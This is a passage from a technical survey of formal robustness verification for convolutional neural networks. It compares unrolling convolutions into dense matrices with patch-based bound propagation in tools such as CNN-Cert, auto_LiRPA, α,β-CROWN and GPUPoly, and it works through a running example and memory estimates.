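$W_{pad}$ adds the border of zeros, and $W_{conv}$ applies the kernel to the padded map. Let $r$ be the side of the input map, $R=r+2p$ the side after padding and $r'$ the side of the output. Counting from 0, pixel $(c,m,n)$ is at position $cr^2+mr+n$ before padding and $cR^2+(m+p)R+(n+p)$ after. For each pixel, $W_{pad}$ has a 1 in the column given by the first position and the row given by the second. All other entries are 0, so the rows for the border contain only zeros and the border is zero for any image.

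$W_{conv}$ has one row per output. The row for output $(c',m',n')$ contains the kernel weight $h_{c'}(c,M,N)$ in column

$$cR^2+(sm'+M)R+(sn'+N),$$

which is the position in the padded map that this weight covers when the kernel stands at $(m',n')$.

Multiplying the two matrices removes the border again. Each column of $W_{pad}$ has a single 1, so the product simply picks out the columns of $W_{conv}$ that belong to real pixels. The entry that links pixel $(c,m,n)$ to output $(c',m',n')$ is

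$$h_{c'}(c,\;m+p-sm',\;n+p-sn'),$$

or zero if that index falls outside the kernel. This is the kernel index that Bai and colleagues use in their convolution sum. The bias vector $\tilde b$ repeats each kernel's bias $r'^2$ times, once for each position in its output channel. It enters once per output here, so the matrix form avoids the repeated bias in Zhang and Xu's printed definition of the layer.

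### The matrix of the running example

For the 4×4 image with padding 1, $W_{pad}$ is a 36×16 matrix with sixteen 1s and twenty rows of zeros. $W_{conv}$ is 16×36, and each row has nine kernel positions, for a total of 144. Of these, 44 fall on the padding and drop out of the product $W_{conv}W_{pad}$. The product is a 16×16 matrix with the remaining 100 kernel positions. Because the middle column of this kernel is zero, only 60 of those entries are non-zero.

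The row for the corner output $(0,0)$, cut into the four rows of the image, is

$$(0,-1,0,0\;|\;0,-1,0,0\;|\;0,0,0,0\;|\;0,0,0,0),$$

and the row for the interior output $(1,1)$ is

$$(1,0,-1,0\;|\;1,0,-1,0\;|\;1,0,-1,0\;|\;0,0,0,0).$$

The rows give −2 and 3 on the original image, as before. Multiplying the sum of the absolute values in each row by $\epsilon=0.1$ again gives the interval radii, 0.2 and 0.6. The verifier needs no special rule for padding because the border weights are gone.

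The whole matrix has a regular pattern:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}B&B&0&0\\B&B&B&0\\0&B&B&B\\0&0&B&B\end{pmatrix},\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0&0\\1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each block connects one row of the image to one row of the output. All the blocks are equal here because the three rows of the kernel are equal. A general 3×3 kernel would give three different blocks, each repeated along its own diagonal.

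### Pooling and normalisation

Average pooling, which replaces each window with its mean, is also linear. Zhang and Xu write it as a matrix whose non-zero entries all equal one divided by the number of positions in the window. For 2×2 windows on the example's 4×4 map, this is a 4×16 matrix with four entries of ¼ in each row. There is no ReLU between average pooling and the dense layer after it, so the verifier can multiply the two matrices into one.

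Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics gathered in training, can also be included in the fully connected network. Those statistics are constant after training, and Boopathy and colleagues write the layer as only scaling and shifting its input. An importer can therefore fold it into the neighbouring weights and biases.

Max-pooling needs separate treatment because the maximum is not a linear function. Zhang and Xu give each window its own matrix of zeros and ones, which selects the window's entries, and then take the largest. They call the result a fully connected layer with a "maxout" activation. This is not a ReLU layer, so a tool that accepts only ReLUs needs the maximum in some other form. A network without max-pooling needs no further rewriting.

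### What the rewriting makes available

Authors who work on activation functions or on optimisation can state their results for weight matrices and leave the layer types aside. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, define a network by one matrix and one bias vector per layer. They deal with convolution in a single sentence, saying that "convolutions can be represented as matrix multiplications". For their purpose this is enough. They bound an activation function $f$ from above by a line with a freely chosen slope $m$, which they raise until it clears the function:

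$$b(m)=\max_{x\in[l,u]} \big(f(x)-mx\big).$$

Every slope gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the best one. This argument applies to each neuron separately, and the verifier uses the matrix only when it carries the lines back to the input.

*(DNN)^2* (2026) states its problem for feed-forward ReLU networks with a weight matrix per layer. Its method depends on the ReLU, which it describes exactly by requiring the positive and negative parts of each pre-activation to be at least zero and their product to be zero. A convolutional network fits this description once the verifier has unrolled it, but the resulting problem may be too large to solve. Relaxations of this family, in their basic form, use a matrix with a row and a column for every variable, so a single layer of 32,768 neurons would need more than a billion entries.

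Any statement that is true of *all* dense networks, such as the soundness of a bound, is also true of a convolutional network rewritten as a dense one. But a theorem that some dense network has a certain property does not show that a convolutional network has it, because unrolled convolutions produce only a small and very regular subset of all matrices.

The matrix form also makes visible the cancellation that interval propagation missed in the running example. The pooled values there equal outputs 5 and 6 for class A and outputs 9 and 10 for class B. Adding the rows of $W$ for outputs 5 and 6 and subtracting those for 9 and 10 gives the margin as a function of the pixels:

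$$(1,1,-1,-1\;|\;0,0,0,0\;|\;0,0,0,0\;|\;-1,-1,1,1)\,\tilde x+2.$$

The zeros belong to the two middle rows of the image, and the eight remaining entries give the minimum margin of 1.2 found earlier.

### The size of the matrix on a colour photograph

An obvious drawback of rewriting convolutions as fully connected layers is the size of the resulting matrices. For example, a first layer with 3×3 kernels, padding 1 and stride 1 that turns a 32×32 photograph with 3 colour channels into 32 channels has $3\cdot 32\cdot 9=864$ weights. The unrolled matrix has $32\cdot 1024=32{,}768$ rows and $3\cdot 1024=3{,}072$ columns, or 100,663,296 entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the matrix takes about 403 MB, while the original weights take about 3.5 kB.

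Almost all of the matrix is zeros. For one input channel and one output channel, each output row depends on three input rows, except the top and bottom output rows, which depend on two because the third is padding. This gives $3\cdot 32-2=94$ pairs of input and output rows. There are also 94 pairs of columns, so $94^2=8{,}836$ entries can be nonzero. With $3\cdot 32=96$ pairs of channels, the total is 848,256, or 0.84% of the matrix.

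Zhang and Xu recommend storing such matrices in a sparse format, which keeps only the non-zero entries. A common sparse format stores a column number beside each value and would need roughly 7 MB for this layer. That is still about 2,000 times the size of the kernels, because it stores every repetition of every weight, but a modern machine can easily handle it. The difference is clearer in their own test network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Its hidden layers have 32,768, 8,192, 16,384, 4,096, 512 and 512 neurons. The six matrices leading into them would have about 573 million entries and take 2.3 GB if written out in full.

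### Hybrid zonotopes on the unrolled network

Zhang and Xu unroll the network because their method needs matrices. They represent the set of values that a layer can take as a hybrid zonotope, which is a set of the form

$$\{\,G^c\xi^c+G^b\xi^b+c \;:\; \xi^c\in[-1,1]^{n_g},\; \xi^b\in\{-1,1\}^{n_b},\; A^c\xi^c+A^b\xi^b=d\,\}.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre. Each entry of $\xi^c$ varies continuously and moves the point along one column of $G^c$, while each entry of $\xi^b$ takes one of two values. The equations at the end constrain the entries of $\xi^c$ and $\xi^b$ jointly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the same sets to networks with feedback, calls the columns of the two matrices continuous and binary generators.

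To apply a linear layer to such a set, we only need to multiply $c$, $G^c$ and $G^b$ by $W$; the equations stay the same. In the running example, the input set is centred on the image and has sixteen sliders, one per pixel, each of which can change its pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction. After the convolution, the centre is $W\tilde x$ and the generators are the columns of $0.1\,W$. Two neurons that depend on the same pixel still share its slider, a dependence that intervals do not record.

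Describing the ReLU exactly requires switches, because its graph over an interval that includes zero consists of a flat line segment and a rising one. A switch selects the segment and a slider sets the position on it. But each switch can double the number of cases, and minimising a margin over the finished set is a mixed-integer problem. Zhang and Xu therefore add a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They keep an unstable ReLU exact only if its interval $[l,u]$ is balanced enough around zero that $|l|/u$ and $u/|l|$ both exceed $\gamma$, and they use the triangle relaxation for the rest. Setting $\gamma=0$ keeps every ReLU exact, while $\gamma=1$ relaxes all the unstable ones. The four unstable neurons in the example have intervals symmetric about zero, so they would stay exact for every $\gamma$ below 1.

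For each hidden layer, the algorithm multiplies the set by the unrolled matrix and bounds every pre-activation with CROWN. It then removes neurons that hardly affect the next layer, replacing their contribution with an interval, and attaches the ReLU graphs of the remaining neurons. An earlier version by the same group found the bounds by solving mixed-integer problems at every layer. CROWN needs much less computation, and Zhang and Xu say that it loses little accuracy.

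Their method is not exact for networks with max-pooling, even at its tightest settings, contrary to their claim. They compute the possible values of each pooled output separately and treat the Cartesian product, which contains every combination of those values, as equal to the true set. But pooled outputs that share pixels cannot take every combination. In the running example, each of the four outputs ranges over [2.4, 3.6], so the product includes (2.4, 2.4, 3.6, 3.6), which has a margin of −0.4 but is not produced by any image in the input set. The construction is still sound because it only adds points. Carrying the shared sliders through the maximum, as they do for the ReLU, would avoid adding them.

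Zhang and Xu test the method on two convolutional networks for MNIST, a collection of 28×28 greyscale digits. Their input set lets every pixel at or above a brightness threshold vary between 0 and $255\delta$, where 255 is white. At $\delta=0.01$ this blacks out the brightest parts of the digit, so the set does not contain the original image. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with those for the usual $\epsilon$-ball around the image. On 1,000 images, they compare the method with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its lower lines.

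| Network | Threshold, δ | Verified, hybrid zonotope | Verified, α-CROWN | Seconds, hybrid zonotope | Seconds, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245, 0.01 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.514 | 0.259 |
| Small | 230, 0.015 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.706 | 0.343 |
| Small | 200, 0.05 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.751 | 0.592 |
| Large | 245, 0.01 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.809 | 0.319 |
| Large | 230, 0.015 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.420 | 0.412 |
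| Large | 200, 0.05 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.604 | 0.655 |

On the largest input set, the method verifies 21 more images in 1,000, its biggest gain, but takes 5.5 times as long. On the smallest set, it verifies no additional images. The gain presumably comes from the exact ReLUs, not the unrolling, and α-CROWN followed by branch and bound might well have verified as many images.

On the CIFAR-10 network, where each pixel varies by 0.001 or 0.01, runs took 3.19 seconds on average and removed about 94% of the neurons. Zhang and Xu don't report how many images they verified. Removing neurons loosens the bounds, so speed alone is weak evidence that the method works at this size. An ordinary desktop computer can, however, process the unrolled form of a network with tens of thousands of neurons.

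### Conv-Reluplex, which applies a dense tool to the head alone

Another option is to give a dense-network verifier only the part of the network that is already dense, which takes less computation than rewriting the whole network. *Conv-Reluplex*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, does this with Reluplex, an early complete verifier for dense ReLU networks. The tool runs one image through the network without building a matrix for the convolution, stores the pooled features, and uses Reluplex to check whether the dense layers' prediction stays the same when each feature changes by at most $\delta$.

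If Reluplex finds a counterexample among the features, the tool tries to convert it back into an image. It first undoes the pooling by lowering every value in a window that exceeds the new pooled value to that value and leaving the others unchanged. Then it undoes the convolution by solving linear constraints for the pixels, which must lie between 0 and 1. The convolution must equal the stored output where that output is positive, and be at most zero where the output is zero. If no image satisfies the constraints, the tool discards the counterexample as spurious.

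A proof about the head applies to images only if there is also a bound on how far pixel changes can move the features, but Xu and colleagues set $\delta$ directly in feature units. In the running example, pixel changes of 0.1 can move each pooled feature by 0.6. The head's smallest margin is $2-4\delta$, which is negative at $\delta=0.6$, so Reluplex would report a counterexample even though the network is robust.

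The conversion back into an image can also fail. The unpooling rule can lower a pooled value but never raise one. If the counterexample is (2.4, 2.4, 3.6, 3.6), the rule lowers the two top windows to 2.4 but leaves the two bottom ones at 3. Any image built from these features scores 6.8 for class A and 6 for class B, so it isn't a counterexample. The constraints also don't keep the new image close to the original. When many images satisfy them, the tool picks one with the largest or smallest pixel sum.

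Xu and colleagues nevertheless produced images that their MNIST network got wrong. For one handwritten 6, Reluplex proved the head robust at $\delta=0.2$, but found a way to change the classification to 5 at 0.3, and also to 8 at 0.5. Retraining on a mixture that included 300 generated images raised accuracy on other generated images from 0% to 99.65% and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by only 0.09 percentage points. The tool is therefore useful for generating training examples, but it verifies only the head, and Xu and colleagues consider it practical only for networks not much larger than this one, which has about 4,000 ReLUs. Unrolling the convolution would let Reluplex search over pixels directly, without the conversion, but would also add more ReLUs.

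### Sparse weights and full bounds

Boopathy and colleagues measured how much running time unrolling adds. They compared their verifier with Fast-Lin, a bound-propagation method for dense networks. They ran two versions of Fast-Lin on the unrolled networks, one using ordinary matrices and the other using sparse matrices. The table gives some of the timings from the appendix to their preprint, *CNN-Cert* (2018).

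| Network | Hidden neurons | Seconds with convolutions kept | Ordinary matrices | Sparse matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 3,380 | 0.06 | 12.7 times as long | 25.2 times as long |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 14,560 | 13.67 | 3.4 times | 1.2 times |
| CIFAR, 5 layers, 20 filters | 58,720 | 98.58 | no time given | 1.2 times |
| CIFAR, 7 layers, 20 filters | 76,400 | 432.05 | no time given | 0.7 times |
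| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 58,240 | 422.15 | no time given | 0.6 times |

The table gives no times for ordinary matrices on any network with 10 or more filters per layer. Sparse matrices do better as the networks grow, and on the last two networks in the table they are faster than keeping the convolutions. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Boopathy and colleagues' method computes somewhat tighter bounds than Fast-Lin, and everything ran in Python on a processor without a graphics card. Still, these times do not support the idea that unrolling is hopelessly slow.

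One likely reason the advantage of convolutions shrinks is that the coefficients used to compute the bounds become less sparse. Backward bound propagation starts with a neuron's row of coefficients and multiplies it by each layer's matrix in turn, applying the ReLU slopes in between. The slopes only rescale entries, but each 3×3 convolution can spread the nonzero entries one pixel further in each direction. In the running example, one convolution links 100 of the 256 pairs of positions. Two in a row would link 196, and three would link them all.

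On a 32×32 map with stride 1 and padding 1, $L$ such convolutions link

$$\big((2L+1)\cdot 32-L(L+1)\big)^2$$

of the 1,048,576 pairs for each pair of channels. That is 0.84% for one layer, 2.3% for two, 6.8% for four, 21% for eight and 59% for sixteen. Strides and pooling make it happen sooner. A row that starts in the dense head is usually full from the first step. A sparse format therefore saves less and less memory as the verifier works backwards, and once most entries are non-zero it takes more than an ordinary array, because it stores the column numbers as well.

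A verifier that keeps the convolution kernels can still use a lot of memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports memory measurements for α,β-CROWN, which keeps them. For a large convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the weights took about 95 MB, while the adjustable ReLU slopes took more than 4 GB.

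## Keeping the convolution intact while computing bounds

Consider a convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32×32 neurons that follows another layer of the same size. Its 3×3 kernels contain 9,216 weights, which take 37 kB. A verifier that uses full arrays needs 1.07 billion coefficients, or 4.3 GB, to bound all 32,768 neurons in the layer by linear functions of the 32,768 neurons before them. But each neuron depends only on a 3×3 window across 32 channels, which is 288 neurons. Storing only those coefficients takes 38 MB.

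The best argument for keeping the convolution is that it saves memory on the bound coefficients. A sparse format can already shrink the unrolled weights to a manageable size, but the coefficients take far more memory than the weights and account for most of the running time. The non-zero coefficients always form a block whose position follows from the stride and the padding, so a verifier that keeps the convolution can store the block without column indices.

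### Backward through one convolution

Suppose backward bound propagation from a quantity $g$, such as a margin or a hidden neuron, has reached the output of a convolution with the bound

$$g\;\ge\;\sum_{c',m',n'}a_{c',m',n'}\,\hat z_{c',m',n'}+r .$$

Each $\hat z$ is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs $z$ plus a bias. Substituting that sum and collecting the terms for each input gives a bound in terms of $z$, with coefficients and constant

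$$a^{in}_{c,m,n}=\sum_{c',m',n'}a_{c',m',n'}\,h_{c'}(c,\;m+p-sm',\;n+p-sn'),\qquad r^{in}=r+\sum_{c',m',n'}a_{c',m',n'}\,b_{c'} .$$

This step loses no precision, because it only replaces each $\hat z$ with an equal expression. The kernel index is the same as in the forward convolution, but the sum runs over outputs instead of inputs, as in the equation for CAPM's dual variables. This operation is a transposed convolution. Deep-learning libraries include fast code for it because training uses it to compute gradients.

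It is also easy to do by hand. For each output with a non-zero coefficient, we place a copy of the kernel, multiplied by that coefficient, over the output's input window. We then add the copies where they overlap. With stride $s$, neighbouring copies are $s$ pixels apart.

Some copies extend into the padding. The verifier discards the coefficients that fall there because they multiply zeros. For the corner neuron of the running example, five of the copy's nine cells lie in the padding, and the other four give −2 ± 0.2, as before.

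With a stride above 1, the kernel can miss the last rows and columns of the input. In the earlier example of an unpadded input of side 6 with a 3×3 kernel and stride 2, the kernel covers only the first five rows and columns, so a standard transposed convolution returns an array of side 5. The verifier has to append a row and a column of zeros for the pixels the kernel never covers.

### The top left pooled value minus the bottom left one

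In the running example, each pooled value lies in [2.4, 3.6], so interval arithmetic gives bounds of [−1.2, 1.2] for the difference between the top left and bottom left values. Backward propagation starts with the coefficients (1, 0, −1, 0) on the flattened vector. Undoing the flattening puts the 1 at position (0,0) of the 2×2 pooled map and the −1 at (1,0).

For every image in the input set, the top left window's largest value is neuron (1,1) of the 4×4 map, and the bottom left window's is neuron (2,1). The verifier therefore moves the two coefficients to those neurons. Both neurons are always positive, so their ReLUs have slope 1 and change nothing. The transposed convolution then adds one copy of the kernel over rows 0 to 2 and subtracts another over rows 1 to 3:

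$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\1&0&-1&0\\1&0&-1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&-1&0\\1&0&-1&0\\1&0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\-1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With these coefficients, the difference is 0 on the original image. Four of the coefficients have absolute value 1 and each pixel can change by up to 0.1, so the difference lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. This range is exact because no step used an approximation.

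The same coefficients also work for other perturbation norms. If the budget $\epsilon$ limits the $p$-norm of the change to the image, the radius is $\epsilon$ times the $q$-norm of the coefficients, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The usual per-pixel budget has $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, so the $q$-norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1 for the whole image, the radius would be $0.1\sqrt4=0.2$.

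### Why each neuron needs its own coefficients

A verifier can store one small array of coefficients for a whole convolutional layer, because the kernel is the same everywhere, but only until the bound computation reaches the first ReLU. The slope used for each ReLU depends on that neuron's bounds, so the coefficients can then differ between positions.

Suppose the running example had a second convolution with the same kernel after the ReLU, instead of pooling. Neuron (1,1) of this convolution adds the ReLU outputs in column 0 of rows 0 to 2 and subtracts those in column 2. Neuron (1,2) does the same with columns 1 and 3. Column 0 is always negative before the ReLU, so its slope is 0, while columns 1 and 2 have slope 1. Column 3 is unstable. Neuron (1,2) subtracts the outputs in column 3, so its lower bound needs an upper bound on them, and the upper line of the triangle has slope 0.5. Each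 of the three rows of coefficients on the pre-activations is therefore (0, 0, −1) for neuron (1,1) but (1, 0, −0.5) for neuron (1,2).

*CNN-Cert* has a formula for these coefficients. For an upper bound on the neuron at position $x$, the coefficient at offset $i$ in its window is

$$A_{x,i}=W^+_i\,\alpha^U_{x+i}+W^-_i\,\alpha^L_{x+i},$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights, and $\alpha^U$ and $\alpha^L$ are the slopes of the upper and lower lines. Boopathy and colleagues write the result as $A * \Phi$, with the usual symbol for a convolution. But $A$ depends on $x$ as well as on $i$, so an ordinary convolution routine cannot compute it. Each neuron needs its own small array of coefficients, which implementers call a patch.

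When an unstable ReLU has a positive coefficient, a lower bound uses the ReLU's lower line, which can have any slope from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN computes bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, whose *Bound Options* documentation gives the default lower slope as 1 if the upper slope is "greater than one" and 0 otherwise. "Greater than one" must be a mistake, because the upper slope $u/(u-l)$ of an unstable ReLU is always below 1. The CROWN rule uses a threshold of one half, which gives slope 1 to neurons whose interval is mostly positive.

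Carrying the coefficients of neuron (1,2) back through the first convolution gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-3&0\\3&0&-4.5&0\\2&0&-3&0\\1&0&-1.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

on the pixels. This is a 5×5 patch that has lost its top row and its right column to the padding. The constant terms of the three upper lines add up to −0.4, so the lower bound is $8-0.4-2=5.6$. Intervals give the same number here, because a single image is the worst case for all six ReLU outputs at once.

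When a network has several convolutions in a row, the verifier has to discard padding coefficients at every layer. The second convolution's neuron at (1,0) reads column −1, which is padding and contains zeros. Leaving the ReLU aside, a verifier that merged the two kernels into a single 5×5 kernel and padded the image by two pixels would instead fill column −1 with convolution outputs of −2 and −3, and so would compute a bound on a different network.

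PyTorch's *Unfold* operation copies each window of a feature map into a separate column. The verifier can apply it to the map of ReLU slopes, using the size, stride and padding of the patches, and then multiply each patch by its column. The padding gets slope 0, so the multiplication also removes the coefficients there. At the input, the verifier unfolds the map of pixel radii instead, again padding it with 0.

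### How patches grow, and where they stop saving memory

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, call the neurons under a patch a dependence set. If $W_j$ is the side of the patch after $j$ steps back, a layer with kernel side $f$ and stride $s$ enlarges it to

$$W_{j+1}=(W_j-1)\,s+f,\qquad W_0=1 .$$

With 3×3 kernels, the side of the patch grows from 3 to 5 to 7 at stride 1, and from 3 to 7 to 15 at stride 2. The paper derives the size formula for layers without padding. Padding doesn't change the patch's size, but it does shift its position. If the patch starts at row $w$ at one layer, it starts at row $sw-p$ at the layer before, where $s$ is the stride and $p$ is the padding. The starting row can therefore be negative, and the verifier has to clear the part of the patch that extends past the edge.

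For a stack of layers like the one at the start of this section, the coefficients for all 32,768 neurons of one layer take the following amounts of memory.

| Convolutions back | Patch | Coefficients per neuron | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 288 | 38 MB |
| 2 | 5×5 | 800 | 105 MB |
| 3 | 7×7 | 1,568 | 206 MB |
| 8 | 17×17 | 9,248 | 1.2 GB |
| 15 | 31×31 | 30,752 | 4.0 GB |
| 16 | 33×33 | 34,848 | 4.6 GB |
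| any number, full arrays | 32×32 | 32,768 | 4.3 GB |

These figures are for one set of bounds, so storing both lower and upper bounds doubles them. After 16 convolutions, the patches take more memory than full arrays, even though only 59% of position pairs are linked, because fixed-size patches also include cells outside the map. It then makes sense to switch to full arrays. On an 8×8 map, the patches take more memory than full arrays after only four convolutions.

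Patches reduce the arithmetic even more than the memory. Carrying 3×3 patches back through one more layer takes 288 × 288 multiplications per neuron, or 2.7 billion for the layer. With full coefficient arrays, the layer would take 309 billion multiplications if the kernels were kept as they are, and 35 trillion if they were unrolled into a full weight matrix. So a verifier that avoids unrolling the weights but still uses full coefficient arrays gets only part of the benefit.

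Patches don't help with the fully connected head because each dense neuron depends on the entire feature map. At the flattening step, the verifier reverses the flattening formula to reshape each neuron's row of coefficients into an array of channels, rows and columns. It then propagates the full array back through the convolutions.

The head has few neurons. In a ten-class network, the verifier needs nine margins, and their coefficients over a final map of 32,768 neurons take 1.2 MB. The coefficients for a dense layer of 512 neurons over the same map take 67 MB. The hidden convolutional layers cause the memory problem because they have the most neurons to bound.

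### CNN-Cert, the first general version

CNN-Cert (Boopathy et al., 2018) derives a pair of linear bounds for each kind of block (convolution with activation, residual, batch normalisation and pooling) and chains them from the output back to the pixels. A residual block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, so the coefficients in its bounds are those of the convolutions plus a 1 at the neuron's own position. Like CAPM, CNN-Cert bounds each ReLU's input by treating that input as the output of a smaller network.

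Boopathy and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin and 11 times over CROWN, both running on unrolled networks, and of 366 times over a method based on linear programming. With the same lines for each ReLU, *CNN-Cert* certifies exactly the same radius as CROWN, so the speed-ups don't reduce precision. But most of the comparisons used only ten test images per network, and the advantage over Fast-Lin shrinks on larger networks, as the earlier timings show. Boopathy and colleagues also describe the running time as similar to that of a forward pass, which understates it because every hidden neuron needs its own backward pass.

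CNN-Cert searches for the largest $\epsilon$ it can certify by testing a value, then raising it if the proof succeeds and lowering it if not. The bounds on hidden neurons also depend on $\epsilon$, so it has to recompute all the bounds for each value. The test printed in the paper subtracts the upper bound on the rival class's score from the lower bound on the correct class's score. Taken literally, this test loses the benefit of backward propagation in the running example, where the margin is again 6.8 − 7.2 = −0.4 instead of 1.2. To keep that benefit, a verifier can append a layer that computes the difference between the scores, as Szász and colleagues do, and propagate backwards from there.

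### The patches mode of auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues extended backward propagation to any network that PyTorch can express. Each operation has a rule that converts coefficients on its output into coefficients on its inputs. The program applies these rules backward from the end of the network, adding coefficients where branches meet. For a convolution, the rule is the transposed convolution. The paper describes the method with every feature map flattened and each layer's coefficients written as a full matrix, with a row for each neuron to be bounded and a column for each neuron in the layer.

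auto_LiRPA (2020), the library that came out of this work, added a memory-efficient version for convolutional layers on graphics processors on 31 October 2020, according to its release notes. Users can now choose between two modes, "patches" and "matrix". MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of MATLAB's 2026 interface to α,β-CROWN, describes patches as the efficient default and matrix as slow but more widely applicable. It says patches may not support all architectures, but doesn't list which ones fail. CTRAIN, a library for training networks so that verifiers can prove them robust, also uses patches by default. A user whose network fails in patches mode can switch to matrix mode. The bounds should be the same apart from rounding, but the network may no longer fit in memory.

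Patches do not shrink the array of adjustable ReLU slopes in α-CROWN, which is the large array that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured. By default, each neuron that α-CROWN bounds has its own set of slopes for the earlier layers. For two layers of 32,768 neurons, these slopes could add another billion numbers, or 4.3 GB. If all the neurons in a layer shared one set, the slopes would take 131 kB. auto_LiRPA offers sharing as an option, with a "slightly looser bound" according to its documentation, but it is off by default in both the library and the MATLAB interface. α,β-CROWN instead stores the slopes in a sparse form by default.

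### GPUPoly and the neurons it can skip

GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, stores each neuron's patch as a small dense block and runs a separate transposed convolution for each neuron. DeepPoly, an earlier program that computes the same bounds, kept a list of neuron numbers and coefficients, which a graphics processor processes inefficiently. If the blocks for a whole layer do not fit in memory, GPUPoly processes the layer in parts. In a residual network, it sends the coefficients back through both branches, aligns the resulting patches because their sizes can differ, and adds them where the branches meet.

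GPUPoly also runs interval propagation through the network first to find neurons that don't need a backward pass. If a neuron's interval already shows that its ReLU is stable, a tighter interval would not improve the relaxation, so GPUPoly does not propagate backwards from that neuron. In the running example, this rules out 12 of the 16 neurons. GPUPoly rechecks the remaining neurons during the backward pass and drops each one as soon as its bounds exclude zero.

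Müller and colleagues compare GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for all hidden neurons and propagates backwards only from the output. The table shows some of their results. "Provable" training adjusts the network so that a verifier can prove its robustness, and "adversarial" training uses images generated by attacks.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | Median time, GPUPoly |
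|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | ordinary | 8/255 | 0 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | provable | 8/255 | 1,672 | 2,838 of 4,615 | 4.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | adversarial | 1/500 | 0 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | provable | 8/255 | 138 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | provable | 8/255 | 126 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

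CROWN-IBP proves nothing for the two networks without provable training, which is good evidence that backward propagation from hidden neurons is worth the memory it uses. A verifier could avoid the memory problem by using intervals for those neurons, but it would then prove very little on ordinary networks.

The paper's headline time of 34.5 ms for a network of almost a million neurons is due more to the training than to the patches. The two versions of ResNet18 have the same number of neurons, yet the median time is about 23,000 times longer for the adversarially trained one, even though its $\epsilon$ is much smaller. With provable training, interval bounds are enough to establish that most ReLUs are stable, so little backward propagation remains. Provable training also lowers accuracy. The provably trained ResNet18 classifies 372 of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 823 for the adversarially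 trained one.

GPUPoly has a median time of 4.54 ms on ConvLarge, compared with 309 seconds for DeepPoly on a CPU, which makes it 68,000 times faster. On ConvSuper, where it can skip less, it is about 1,000 times faster. Both comparisons change the hardware, the storage and the early stopping together, so they don't show how much the patches contribute. The clearest evidence for patches is that full CROWN on a GPU, with ordinary matrix routines, ran out of memory on most of these networks. Müller and colleagues concluded that general libraries such as PyTorch cannot exploit this kind of sparsity. That seems too strong now, because auto_LiRPA runs on PyTorch and added its own memory-efficient version a few months after their preprint.

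GPUPoly's printed pseudocode can give unsound bounds if implemented as written. It resets a coefficient to zero each time a copy of the kernel reaches it, so where copies overlap, only the last one counts. For the difference between the two left pooled values, the subtracted copy would overwrite the added one in rows 1 and 2, giving bounds of [−2.8, −1.2]. The true value at the original image is 0, which lies outside these bounds. GPUPoly's results match DeepPoly's, so the actual program presumably sets the array to zero once, before the loops.

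### Pushing images forward

A verifier can also keep the convolution while working from the pixels towards the output. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two tools that do this, NNV and nnenum. Both use ImageStars, which are sets of the form

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha\le d\,\Big\}.$$

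The centre $c$ and the generators $v_i$ are images, or feature maps deeper in the network, and the inequalities limit the coefficients $\alpha_i$. This representation is much like the hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu without the binary variables, except that every generator keeps its channels, rows and columns.

The verifier passes such a set through a convolution by applying the full layer to the centre and the layer without its bias to each generator. The inequalities don't change. Padding needs no special rule because the ordinary convolution adds zeros around the centre and each generator. According to its developers, nnenum can pass sets through every linear layer that the standard ONNX software supports, including convolutions with arbitrary settings. A tool can use such software to compute a generator's output without the bias by running the layer on the generator and subtracting the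 layer's output for an all-zero image.

The running example has one generator per pixel, as in the hybrid zonotope. After the convolution, the generator for pixel (0,0) is 0.1 at outputs (0,1) and (1,1). To bound the difference between neurons (1,1) and (2,1), the verifier compares the two positions in every generator. The generators for rows 1 and 2 have equal values at both positions, so they cancel. Four of the others contribute 0.1 each, which again gives [−0.4, 0.4].

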